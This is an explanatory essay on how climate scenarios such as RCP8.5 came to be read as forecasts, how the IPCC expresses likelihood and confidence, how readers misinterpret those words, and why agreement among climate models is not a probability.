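They wrote that the assumption needed further investigation, and gave two reasons why the highest scenarios might deserve less weight. Governments would probably act against the severe ozone pollution that some of those scenarios imply, and climate damage might slow the economic growth that drives the emissions. They added that governments would probably respond quickly if warming were rapid and did the expected harm.

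Weighting the scenarios differently could greatly change the published 0.6 per cent chance of passing 5.8°C, but on Wigley and Raper's other assumptions that outcome would still be unlikely. The 0.6 per cent is an average over 35 scenarios, so the individual figures must add up to 35 times that, or about 21 per cent. Even if all of that risk came from one scenario, somebody who was certain that the world would follow it would put the chance of passing 5.8°C at about 21 per cent, 35 times the published figure.

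All 35 scenarios also assume no climate policy, so the interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C is a projection for a world that takes no deliberate action on climate. Anyone who quotes it as a 90 per cent interval for actual warming is assuming that such action has no chance of happening.

### Weighting ranges instead of curves

Part of the dispute comes from asking for the probability of a single emissions curve rather than of a range. It is sensible to ask how likely total emissions this century are to fall within a certain range, and forecasters could bet on the answer. A single curve has no useful probability, so the emissions team could hardly have assigned one to each of its 40 curves.

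This requires two further decisions, the first of which is how to group the futures. The emissions team sorted its scenarios both by storyline and by total carbon dioxide emissions. One storyline can lead to very different totals, so a probability for the A1 storyline is not a probability for any particular amount of carbon dioxide. The total is more useful to a climate modeller, but someone studying poverty may care more about the storyline.

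The second decision is what risk to assign to each range. In the flood example, the middle scenario has a risk of 10 per cent, but the risk across the range of futures around it might run from 4 to 22 per cent and could easily average 12 per cent. Anyone who gives the range a weight of 35 per cent should multiply that weight by the 12 per cent average, not by the middle scenario's 10 per cent.

Some researchers estimate probabilities for emissions by counting how often a result appears across published models, but this method has the same weakness as Wigley and Raper's equal weights. Others ask experts for probability distributions for inputs such as population and economic growth, then draw values from them thousands of times. Drawing each input separately can produce implausible combinations, such as a world that grows very rich while its technology stands still.

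In 2008, van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise that Brian O'Neill had earlier used for population. They gave no probabilities to the storylines from the 2000 report, but did give them to the inputs within each storyline. They reasoned that nobody can say much about economic growth over a century, because it depends on things like whether globalisation continues, but that assuming rapid globalisation makes the range of likely growth rates narrower and easier to judge. They ran an energy model 750 times with inputs chosen this way. Without climate policy, carbon dioxide emissions from energy over the 21st century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 2,900 to 9,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

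Part of that range comes from differences between the storylines and part from uncertainty within them. The method shows how much comes from each, and it limits the experts to questions they have some hope of answering. It does not give the engineer a single figure for flood risk, because the storylines still have no weights.

### Does "plausible" already contain a probability?

Several teams have since published probabilistic projections of emissions, including Liu and Raftery in 2021 and groups led by Rennert and by Moore in 2022. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the CMIP7 scenarios, accepted that such studies can be valuable but did not use them to assign probabilities to their own scenarios. The studies depend on choices of method and on subjective judgements that the designers say are "not widely shared across the community". The designers left it to other researchers to assess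 how likely the finished scenarios are.

Some researchers object to weighting scenarios at all. Nearly two decades after the exchange in *Nature*, Lawrence (2020) rejected weighting for climate risk assessment in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*. The CMIP7 designers object more narrowly, because people disagree about the weights. That is a good reason not to publish one official set, but someone could still publish three or four sets from people who disagree, so that users could see whether the differences affect their plans.

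The designers' own method also relies on subjective judgements about likelihood, because every scenario has to be plausible. They dropped the emissions of SSP5-8.5 because cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends had made them implausible, which amounts to judging their probability negligible. They also judge High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios in between.

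Calling a scenario "plausible" implies only a vague minimum probability, which hardly helps the engineer in the flood example. With no information about the weights, the town's risk could be anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent. If "plausible" means that the range of futures around each scenario has at least a 5 per cent chance, the risk could still be anywhere from 3.4 per cent, with 90 per cent of the weight on the low scenario, to about 37 per cent, with 90 per cent on the high scenario.

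The ranking helps much more. If the middle scenario is also at least as likely as either of the other two, the risk must be between about 7 and 24 per cent. That rules out the second engineer's 6 per cent without anyone stating an exact probability. It does not settle whether to build the wall, because the town's limit of 10 per cent is still within the range.

The 5 per cent in this calculation is invented, because the CMIP7 designers do not say how low a probability must be to count as "negligible". One modeller might take it to mean less than 1 in 20, and another less than 1 in 1,000. Both could then call a scenario plausible even though one thinks it 50 times as likely as the other does. If asked to design a scenario "as high as plausible", the second modeller would also choose much higher emissions than the first.

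For the High scenario, even the minimum is uncertain, because its designers left out climate damage to the economy. High could have a good chance of happening if warming did no such damage, but almost no chance in the real world.

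## How did the RCP8.5 scenario come to be read as a forecast?

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways behind the climate projections in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. Its designers published it in 2011 as a high-end case and gave it no probability. But scientists, officials and journalists came to describe it as what would happen without climate policy. When the CMIP7 designers dropped it in 2026, the president of the United States treated the decision as an admission that a forecast had failed.

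### A high-end case from the start

The RCP team began by reviewing 324 published scenarios, of which 37 met its criteria. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) explains that, in making the final choice, the team wanted an even number of pathways so that none would sit clearly in the middle, and wanted them about 2 watts per square metre apart so that climate models would produce distinguishable results. These are good reasons when designing experiments, but they have nothing to do with how likely the emissions are.

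The forcing in RCP8.5 was higher than in about nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy. That ranking does not mean that RCP8.5 had a 10 per cent chance of happening. To get emissions this high, the modellers assumed a population of 12 billion by 2100 and slow progress in clean technology. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, put the resulting growth in coal use at about fivefold. In their 2011 overview, van Vuuren and colleagues told users that the pathways "should not be interpreted as forecasts".

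### How it became "business as usual"

Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who built RCP8.5, themselves described it in 2011 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". According to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, they meant that it was at the high end of the many scenarios without climate policy. Riahi told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer".

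"Business as usual" can mean any world without new climate policy, or the world to expect without it. The IPCC had used the phrase since its first report in 1990. Pielke and Ritchie write in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) that it stood for where the world was heading. Many readers would therefore already have known it in the second sense.

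The choice of pathways made the misreading easier. Only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy, so a researcher who wanted to compare "policy" with "no policy" had one obvious choice for the latter. The IPCC said in 2014 that scenarios without additional efforts led to pathways between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, but the run behind RCP6.0 included some climate policy and did not look like a baseline. Other baselines were due with the SSPs in about 2012 but did not come out until 2017.

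According to *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026), the 2018 US National Climate Assessment treated RCP8.5 as the reference case and RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy. This comparison was unsound because the four RCPs came from different models. Their designers had warned that users could not attribute the differences between them to climate policy.

Climate modellers had their own reason to prefer a high scenario, because it makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose each degree of warming cuts a region's rainfall by 3 per cent, while chance alone can move the average for a decade by 5 per cent either way. At 2°C of warming the cut is 6 per cent, which is hard to tell from an unlucky decade. At 5°C it is 15 per cent, which is easy to detect. A researcher who wants to know whether warming dries the region should therefore run the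 high scenario, even if emissions will never go that high. But if someone then quotes the 15 per cent in a report on the region's future, readers may take it as a forecast.

Most of the people who could have objected to reading RCP8.5 as a forecast were energy modellers, who knew it was a high-end case. Climate modellers received it as a set of gas concentrations, with little information about the society that would produce them. Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers in either field still understood why the RCPs and SSPs existed.

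Journalists then repeated the label. When two critics of the scenario argued that it was no longer a sensible picture of business as usual, Inside Climate News reported their argument in *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* but still wrote that RCP8.5 had been meant to show policymakers a "business as usual" world.

### How often did studies use it this way?

Hausfather wrote in 2019 that "hundreds" of papers had called RCP8.5 business as usual, an estimate rather than a systematic count. The more exact figures cover any use of the scenario, including papers that treat it properly as a high-end case and papers that mention it only to criticise it. Pielke and Ritchie searched Google Scholar and found almost 7,200 papers using RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or about 14 a day. By 2026, Pielke put the combined rate for RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5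 at about 30 a day. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, reports 105,000 papers that mention RCP8.5 and guesses that perhaps most of them use it inappropriately.

Pielke reports that RCP8.5 accounted for about a third of all references to the RCPs in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, more than half in the US assessment of 2018 and nearly 60 per cent in the IPCC's special report on the ocean and ice. An even split among the four pathways would have given each a quarter. RCP8.5's share was not far above that in the Fifth Assessment Report, but it was more than double that in the two later reports.

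### The critics and their answers

In *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia explain that energy modellers once treated the coal supply as virtually unlimited because they relied on figures showing enough for 300 years or more at current rates of production. BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) reported that those figures counted all the coal geologists had identified, including coal that may be impossible to mine. There might not be enough accessible coal to produce the emissions in RCP8.5.

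This is a strong objection to RCP8.5 as an expected future, but it does not prove the scenario impossible. Reserves are the part of a resource that companies can extract profitably with current technology, so they can grow if prices rise or mining improves. The CMIP7 team accepted a High scenario in which fossil fuel use exceeds known reserves.

In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. One of their concerns was that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme impacts "can make mitigation seem harder than it actually is" (quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, a University of Hamburg blog post). RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, did not object to dropping the phrase "business as usual" but called the change "just not very substantive". The change matters little for a paper on the physics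 of monsoons, where an editor can fix the label by changing a sentence, but it matters more for a study of how much money climate policy would save, because the answer depends on the baseline.

Others defended the scenario. Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* summarised a 2020 commentary in which Schwalm and colleagues argued that RCP8.5 was the closest match to emissions since 2005 and the most useful scenario up to 2050. Peters had already told Hausfather that a match so far means little, because scenarios all start from the same base year and so all look on track in the early years.

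Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, also defended the business-as-usual label. In a reply quoted by Heins in *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*, they wrote that RCP8.5 had long been described as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies, and that this "remains 100% accurate". They were right that the scenario had no climate policy, but critics objected that people took it as what would happen without such policy, when it was only one possibility.

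Experts also disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5 per cent chance among futures with no climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35 per cent. Because the survey figure assumed no climate policy, the experts' overall estimate would presumably have been lower.

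According to Pielke and Ritchie, the organisers of the next round of climate model runs still gave SSP5-8.5 the highest priority after the SSPs arrived, partly so that modellers could compare the results with older ones. They did so even though only one of the five SSPs, SSP5, could produce a forcing of 8.5. Its designers wrote that so high a level emerged only "under a relatively narrow range of circumstances", and their middle pathway reached about 6.5 without climate policy. SSP5-8.5 also assumed a small, rich population instead of the large, poor one in RCP8.5.

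AR6's volume on physical science attached no likelihood to its scenarios, but the chapter that said so also called the likelihood of emissions like those in RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 "low". A year later, the volume on cutting emissions stated that high-end scenarios were not typical business-as-usual projections and should not be presented as such. But according to Climate Matters, RCP8.5 appeared more often than any other scenario in the other two volumes.

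### The retirement and the president's post

The CMIP7 designers wrote in April 2026 that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work, told Harvey (*The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, 2026) that nobody had decided this in advance. The committee asked the emissions modelling teams how high emissions in a high scenario could go, and concluded that 8.5 was too extreme to be useful to policymakers. Some researchers involved had expected the replacement to be somewhat higher.

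The US government had already criticised RCP8.5 in a 2025 executive order. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that on 17 May 2026 President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" and wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

The IPCC had made no such admission. The new scenarios came from a CMIP committee, and the IPCC last wrote its own set in 2000. No one had found an error in the projections either, and they are no less accurate if emissions stay lower than in RCP8.5. Trump's complaint does apply to the people who had presented RCP8.5 as the expected future, because they had made a poor prediction.

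Hausfather and colleagues replied that the scenario had never been a forecast, as did Eos. Van Vuuren told Harvey that the people celebrating had missed half the story, because the designers had also retired the scenarios in which warming stayed below 1.5°C throughout.

### Did the world change, or was the path never credible?

The CMIP7 designers' phrase "have become implausible" implies that RCP8.5 was once plausible. Hausfather and colleagues point out that global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in the decade before the scenario was published, and that clean energy was still expensive and electric cars were rare. Solar and wind power then became much cheaper, and governments adopted climate policies.

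Liebreich calls that wording a "fig-leaf" for people who had relied on RCP8.5 for a decade too long. *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, from the US think tank AEI, argues that Hausfather and Peters spun Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's finding about flawed assumptions into a story of progress. If the coal was never there to burn, cheap solar panels cannot have prevented its use. Pielke adds that the three models behind the other RCPs could not reach a forcing of 8.5 under any assumptions. However, the 2011 review found about 40 published scenarios with a similar forcing, so RCP8.5 was not an outlier when its designers chose it.

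Hausfather and colleagues accept part of both explanations and try to measure the progress. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than a preliminary version of the Medium scenario, which reaches about 2.8°C. They consider the average of the no-policy baselines in the AR6 database, about 3.5°C, a fairer picture of where the world had been heading. By that measure, about 0.7°C of the difference reflects progress in policy and technology, and the other 1.0°C comes from starting with an unusually high baseline.

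The estimate is rough, as its authors acknowledge, because nobody can observe the world that would have existed without the progress. It also treats the average of published scenarios as an expectation, which is as weak a step as weighting them equally. Many of the baselines date from after 2011 and already include some of the fall in clean energy costs, which would make 0.7°C too low. But Pielke and Ritchie argue that all the baselines assume too much coal. If so, the 3.5°C starting point was too high, and 0.7°C is too high as well. In a separate series, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows government policies, has lowered the warming it expects from existing policies by about 1°C since 2015.

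Most of the disagreement is about how improbable a scenario must be to count as implausible. Someone who thought RCP8.5 had a 5 per cent chance in 2011 and almost none today can say the world has avoided it. A reader with a stricter standard would say that 5 per cent was already too low to justify so much attention. Both can accept that expected warming has fallen, but by much less than 1.7°C.

### Extreme scenarios as stress tests

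Some modellers defend RCP8.5 by arguing that planners need to know what could go badly wrong. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Harvey that people buy insurance against the worst outcomes, not the likely ones. Van Vuuren also defended the scenario, telling Hausfather that forcing could get that high with lower human emissions if, for example, warming released more greenhouse gas from thawing tundra. When researchers fed the emissions behind RCP8.5 into models that simulate the carbon cycle, the forcing averaged about 8.75 instead of 8.5.

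Pielke replies that an implausible scenario is "worse than useless" to an engineer designing a flood barrier or a bank testing its loans, because it can lead them to put money in the wrong places. The insurance comparison does not really answer this objection, since people buying insurance also consider the price of the policy and the chance of ever needing it. A city can use RCP8.5 to learn at what point its flood barrier would fail, but to decide whether a higher barrier is worth the cost, it also needs at least a rough idea of how likely conditions are to reach that point.

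Planners can also test for extreme warming without assuming extreme emissions. Hausfather and colleagues found about a 2 per cent chance that warming would reach 4°C by 2100 in the preliminary Medium scenario, because the climate might be more sensitive than the central estimate suggests. An engineer can therefore design for 4°C and say roughly how unlikely it is under those emissions.

### "Forecasts" again

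In a *New York Times* opinion article on 22 September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called results from the new scenarios "forecasts". They wrote that current policies gave about even odds of 3°C of warming by 2100, and about a 25 per cent chance of more than 4°C by 2150. The next day, Pielke (2026) objected in *Fool Us Once* that the IPCC makes projections that depend on scenarios, not forecasts. The figures also came from an article by Hausfather, not from the climate science community as a whole.

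Pielke is right about the word "forecasts". The 25 per cent is a projection, and it would hold as a forecast only if governments left their policies unchanged for well over a century. Hausfather and Wallace-Wells mentioned "today's policies" when they gave the odds, so a careful reader could see the condition, but the word "forecasts" makes it easy for other readers to overlook it.

Pielke also accuses the two of quietly reintroducing RCP8.5. Total carbon dioxide emissions in the High scenario by 2150 are about as large as those in RCP8.5 by 2100, so the warming is similar. The designers extended their scenarios beyond 2100 to study how the Earth responds over centuries, and did not use integrated assessment models to work out what society would be like, which is a good reason not to treat the figures for 2150 as forecasts. But this does not make the physics wrong, and saying "by 2150, if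 emissions keep rising" does not repeat the old mistake. In the passages Pielke quotes, though, the article moves from studies of 4 to 5°C "this century" to odds for 2150, and a hurried reader could easily miss the change of date.

### How a scenario turns into a forecast

People who read a projection as a forecast are setting P(S), the probability of the scenario, to 1, usually without meaning to. The condition usually gets lost as a result passes from one group to the next. Scenario writers know their assumptions, and the modellers who use the scenario know at least that it has some. But the condition is easy to cut, and by the time the result reaches a headline, only a number and a date are left.

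When scenarios come without probabilities, users look for other signs of which one to expect. They settled on IS92a because it was in the middle of the range. The RCP designers avoided a middle scenario, but users settled on RCP8.5 because it was the only baseline. Users could misread a set of AI scenarios in the same way if governments do nothing in only one of them.

People can also mistake a widely used scenario for a likely one. Researchers may pick a scenario because it gives a clear signal or because earlier studies used it, and journals and press offices favour striking results. A newcomer who finds the same scenario in thousands of papers will reasonably suppose that experts expect it to happen. A scenario used this widely is hard to abandon, because a team that switches can no longer compare its results with older ones. Pielke calls the outcome a failure of scientific integrity,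 but sees no need to suppose bad faith or a conspiracy.

The mistake of reading an extreme scenario as a forecast can go uncorrected for years, because the scenario can stay close to the data that long before visibly diverging. When it does diverge, people who took it for a forecast conclude that the forecasters were wrong, and they may also distrust the next set of scenarios.

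## How does the IPCC say how sure it is, and do readers understand it?

People who took RCP8.5 for a forecast overlooked the condition it depended on. Readers who remember the condition can still misjudge the probability. The IPCC tries to prevent this by giving its authors a fixed set of words for how sure they are, and psychologists have tested those words on thousands of people.

The IPCC's current rules date from a 2010 meeting of all three working groups in California. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February 2026 workshop still relies on the note. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of its next physical-science volume to expert review in August, so that report will probably use the 2010 scales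 too.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is a probability range for an outcome.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100 per cent), "more likely than not" (above 50 per cent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 per cent).

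The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent chance is both "very likely" and "likely". Strictly, "likely" gives only a minimum, since it covers everything from 66 per cent up. IPCC authors are supposed to use "about as likely as not" only when they have grounds for a probability near the middle of the scale, not when they don't know.

Confidence is a rating of the evidence and agreement behind a finding. IPCC authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no set formula for this, so two teams could reach different levels from the same grades. Confidence is not a probability. For example, a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

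IPCC authors choose a scale based on how much they know. If they understand a process poorly, they report only the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they add a confidence level where they can. If they can give a range, they also give its likelihood where possible. They normally give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence, and then they don't have to state the confidence. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact.

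The IPCC sometimes uses its likelihood and confidence scales in the same sentence. In AR6, it gives a very likely range for climate sensitivity of 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence). The evidence against very low values is stronger than the evidence against very high ones, and "very likely" alone would not show this difference.

*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors used the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) and that the difference between the scales remains unclear. It also finds that the use of confidence terms kept growing in the special reports. This is awkward for planners, who cannot put "medium confidence" into a calculation.

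### One line of AR6, taken apart

Under SSP2-4.5, the intermediate scenario in AR6, the IPCC gives a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming and a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. The outcome, Y, is that the global temperature averaged over 2081–2100 will be between 2.1 and 3.5°C above the 1850–1900 average. "Very likely" is the probability, and "under SSP2-4.5" is the condition. In symbols:

P(warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C | SSP2-4.5) ≥ 0.9

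This leaves a chance of up to 10 per cent that warming falls outside the range even if emissions follow the scenario exactly. If that chance is split evenly between the two ends, warming has up to a 1 in 20 chance of passing 3.5°C. The best estimate is also nearer the bottom of the range than the top, so warming could exceed it by more than it could fall short.

The line gives no probability for the scenario itself, so it is a projection and not a prediction. According to the IPCC, warming is extremely likely (at least 95 per cent) to pass 2°C this century under SSP2-4.5, unlikely to do so under SSP1-2.6 and extremely unlikely (at most 5 per cent) under SSP1-1.9. These statements do not contradict each other, because each assumes different emissions.

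### From model runs to a likelihood

For late-century temperature, the IPCC did not use the simplest method of getting a likelihood in either AR5 or AR6, which would be to run all the models, drop the top and bottom 5 per cent of the results and call the rest "very likely".

In AR5, the middle 90 per cent of model results under RCP4.5 showed warming of 1.1 to 2.6°C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of AR5, calls this range only "likely", a judgement that allows for what the models might be missing. It explains that there are relatively few models and that research groups contribute results voluntarily, so the sampling is "neither systematic nor comprehensive". Some flaws are also common to all the models, so counting how many models agree cannot reveal them.

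*Implications of expert assessment of climate model (in)adequacy*, a briefing led by Erica Thompson of the London School of Economics, calculates the size of that allowance. It gives warming a two-in-three chance of falling inside the range and a one-in-ten chance of falling outside because of uncertainties already in the models. That leaves about a one-in-four chance that it falls outside for reasons nobody has modelled. This calculation treats "likely" as exactly 66 per cent. The word can also mean anything above that, and the IPCC had no separate term for, say, 80 per cent, so one in four is an upper limit.

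Even so, the calculation is a useful warning to anyone building a sea wall that the top of a "likely" range is not a worst case. If warming is equally likely to fall above or below the range, it could have as much as a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. Insurers, by comparison, plan for events with a 1-in-200 chance of happening in a given year. Flood estimates are even more uncertain because they come from feeding the climate results into further models.

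Climate Lab Book's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows that the IPCC set its own assessed range beside the raw model ranges. The IPCC judged it likely, with medium confidence, that 2016–2035 would be 0.3 to 0.7°C warmer than 1986–2005.

By AR6, some climate models overestimated the rate of warming. On average, the new models had a higher climate sensitivity than both the previous generation and the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. The IPCC attributes the increase to clouds, which amplify warming about 20 per cent more in the new models. Some models also simulated past warming above or below the observed range. Simply averaging the models would have included the excess warming in the projections.

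The IPCC therefore constrained its temperature projections with observations, using the models' record on past warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity. In a simplified example with invented numbers, five models project warming of 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.0°C, an average of 3.0°C. The last two also show far more warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded. If each of those two gets a quarter of the weight of the others, the average drops to 2.7°C.

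This let the IPCC use a stronger label. The AR6 range for SSP2-4.5 is 1.4°C wide and labelled "very likely", whereas the AR5 range for RCP4.5, which has the same nominal forcing, was 1.5°C wide and labelled only "likely". The IPCC used such constraints for surface temperature, ocean warming and sea level, but had no equally robust method for other quantities, such as rainfall.

Even with observations, somebody still has to judge how much a model's past record counts. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty in how a system works, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, and required a "traceable account" of the reasoning in the chapter. There is a separate dispute over whether a set of models can support any probability at all.

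### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability the authors had in mind in each. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could click to open the IPCC's table defining the probability terms. The other two groups saw percentages beside each term, either the IPCC's ranges or narrower ones.

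| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without percentages in the text | Median reading with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader who saw no percentages did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The median estimate for "very likely" was close to the IPCC's meaning, but a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70 per cent. Adding percentages to the text cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 per cent. The table alone, which is what a careful reader of an IPCC report has, helped less.

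Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as it being "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. The double negatives might explain some of the confusion, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

A much larger study followed in 2014, collecting almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Each participant read eight IPCC sentences, either with the table available or with the percentages printed beside the terms. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, while *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us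 About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) gave a mean of 62 per cent.

Printing the percentages roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms, from 16 to 32 per cent for "very unlikely" and from 19 to 37 per cent for "very likely". Across all the terms, the share rose from 27 to 40 per cent, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Adding these few characters clearly helped, but most readings were still wrong.

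The percentages also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages, which matters because the words do not translate evenly. *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

Budescu recommended always printing a range beside the term and letting authors narrow it when they know more. The 2009 results support letting authors narrow the range, since volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower answers. Budescu also wanted to move the boundaries to match ordinary usage. In a reanalysis of British and Australian answers, boundaries drawn from everyday usage raised the share of correct readings from 26 to around 40 per cent. Part of that gain probably comes from widening the IPCC's narrow extreme categories, since an answer is more likely to fall within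 a wider range.

IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the 2014 study. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, quoted one who said the panel should consider it carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the current terms, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them. But people who misread a term without noticing would not object to it. AR6 still printed "very likely" in its temperature findings with no percentage beside it.

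*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports a further problem at the low end of the scale, based on eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, UK residents looked at a chart of how many models projected each amount of sea-level rise, then chose a value to complete a sentence. When the sentence used "it is unlikely", 60 per cent picked a rise that no model had produced, compared with 11 per cent when it used "there is a small possibility". Most participants understood the chart, and those who answered every question about it correctly picked such a value just as often as the others.

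The wording also affected how much agreement people thought there was among scientists. When participants were told that warming of 3°C was "unlikely", they guessed on average that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree. The average guess was 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The participants were members of the British public, so officials who read such reports for work may react differently. The results are still a good reason to include the number when describing a small chance of a disaster, from AI or anything else.

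### When the condition falls off the chart

People in these experiments had to give a number for a probability word or say how much scientists agreed. They did not have to say what condition the number depended on, so better scores do not show that anyone noticed it.

One of the 2007 IPCC sentences in Budescu's first study begins "Continued greenhouse gas emissions at or above current rates would cause further warming", so anyone who quotes the whole sentence includes the condition. On a chart, the condition may appear only as a code in the legend, such as "SSP2-4.5", which a newcomer won't understand and which is easy to crop out.

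The condition can also become less clear without any cropping. The blog Exploring the Problem Space combines AR6's five ranges into one and reports that warming by 2100 is "very likely" to be between 1.0 and 5.7°C. This is correct if emissions follow any of the five scenarios, because under each one warming has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within those limits. Much of the spread comes from differences in emissions, since the best estimates alone run from 1.4°C under the lowest scenario to 4.4°C under the highest. But a reader who sees only the combined range could easily conclude that scientists have little idea how the climate will respond.

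Printing percentages would not solve this problem. "At least a 90 per cent chance of 2.1 to 3.5°C" is clearer than "very likely", but if someone copies the SSP2-4.5 result without naming the scenario, either wording becomes a forecast that the IPCC did not make.

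## When climate models agree, how probable is their result?

Suppose researchers run 20 climate models under the same emissions scenario, and in 18 of them summers in a farming region become drier by the end of the century. The share of models that agree on a result is not the probability of that result, so we can't conclude that P(Y | S), the probability of drier summers under that scenario, is 90 per cent.

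About nine in ten models show drying in the region. We can treat that share as a 90 per cent chance of real drying only if the real climate behaves like one more model drawn from the same pool.

One could also treat the models as jurors answering a yes-or-no question. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, as long as each juror is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. Suppose each model is right 60 per cent of the time. Each model that shows drying then multiplies the odds of drying by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each model that doesn't divides them by 1.5. An 18–2 vote for drying multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 16, or about 657, so somebody who began with even odds should end up more than 99.8 per cent sure. If each model is right only half the time, the same vote leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

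According to the philosopher Wendy Parker, in *Climate Science* (2024), the IPCC marks a change as "robust" on its AR6 maps where at least 80 per cent of models agree on its direction and at least 66 per cent show a change larger than natural variability. The IPCC attaches no probability to that agreement, although readers often assume such results are likely to be correct.

### Why 18 out of 20 is not 90 per cent

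The 20 models are the ones that happened to exist, which researchers call an ensemble of opportunity. Each modelling group tries to build the most realistic model it can, not the driest or hottest that the evidence allows, so nobody has sampled the full range of uncertainty. The percentage of models that agree is therefore not an estimate of probability, just as a poll of whoever walks past the pollster's office is not an estimate for the whole country.

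The models are also related. Groups share code and rely on the same theory, and some enter several versions of one model. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose every model's error has the same typical size, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Averaging n unrelated estimates divides the variance of the error (the square of its typical size) by n. With a correlation of r, averaging divides it only by

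n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the effective number of models. Twenty models whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. If each is typically wrong by 0.5°C, their average will typically be wrong by 0.36°C, compared with 0.11°C if their errors were unrelated. Adding models hardly helps, since a hundred count as 1.98 and no number can count as more than 2, because half of each model's error variance comes from an error they all share. The same arithmetic applies to a pool of AI forecasters who have all read the same few reports.

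The formula applies to averages, not votes, but it roughly shows how dependence affects the jury. If the 16-vote lead shrinks in the same proportion, to about 1.5 votes, the probability of drying falls from over 99.8 per cent to about 65 per cent.

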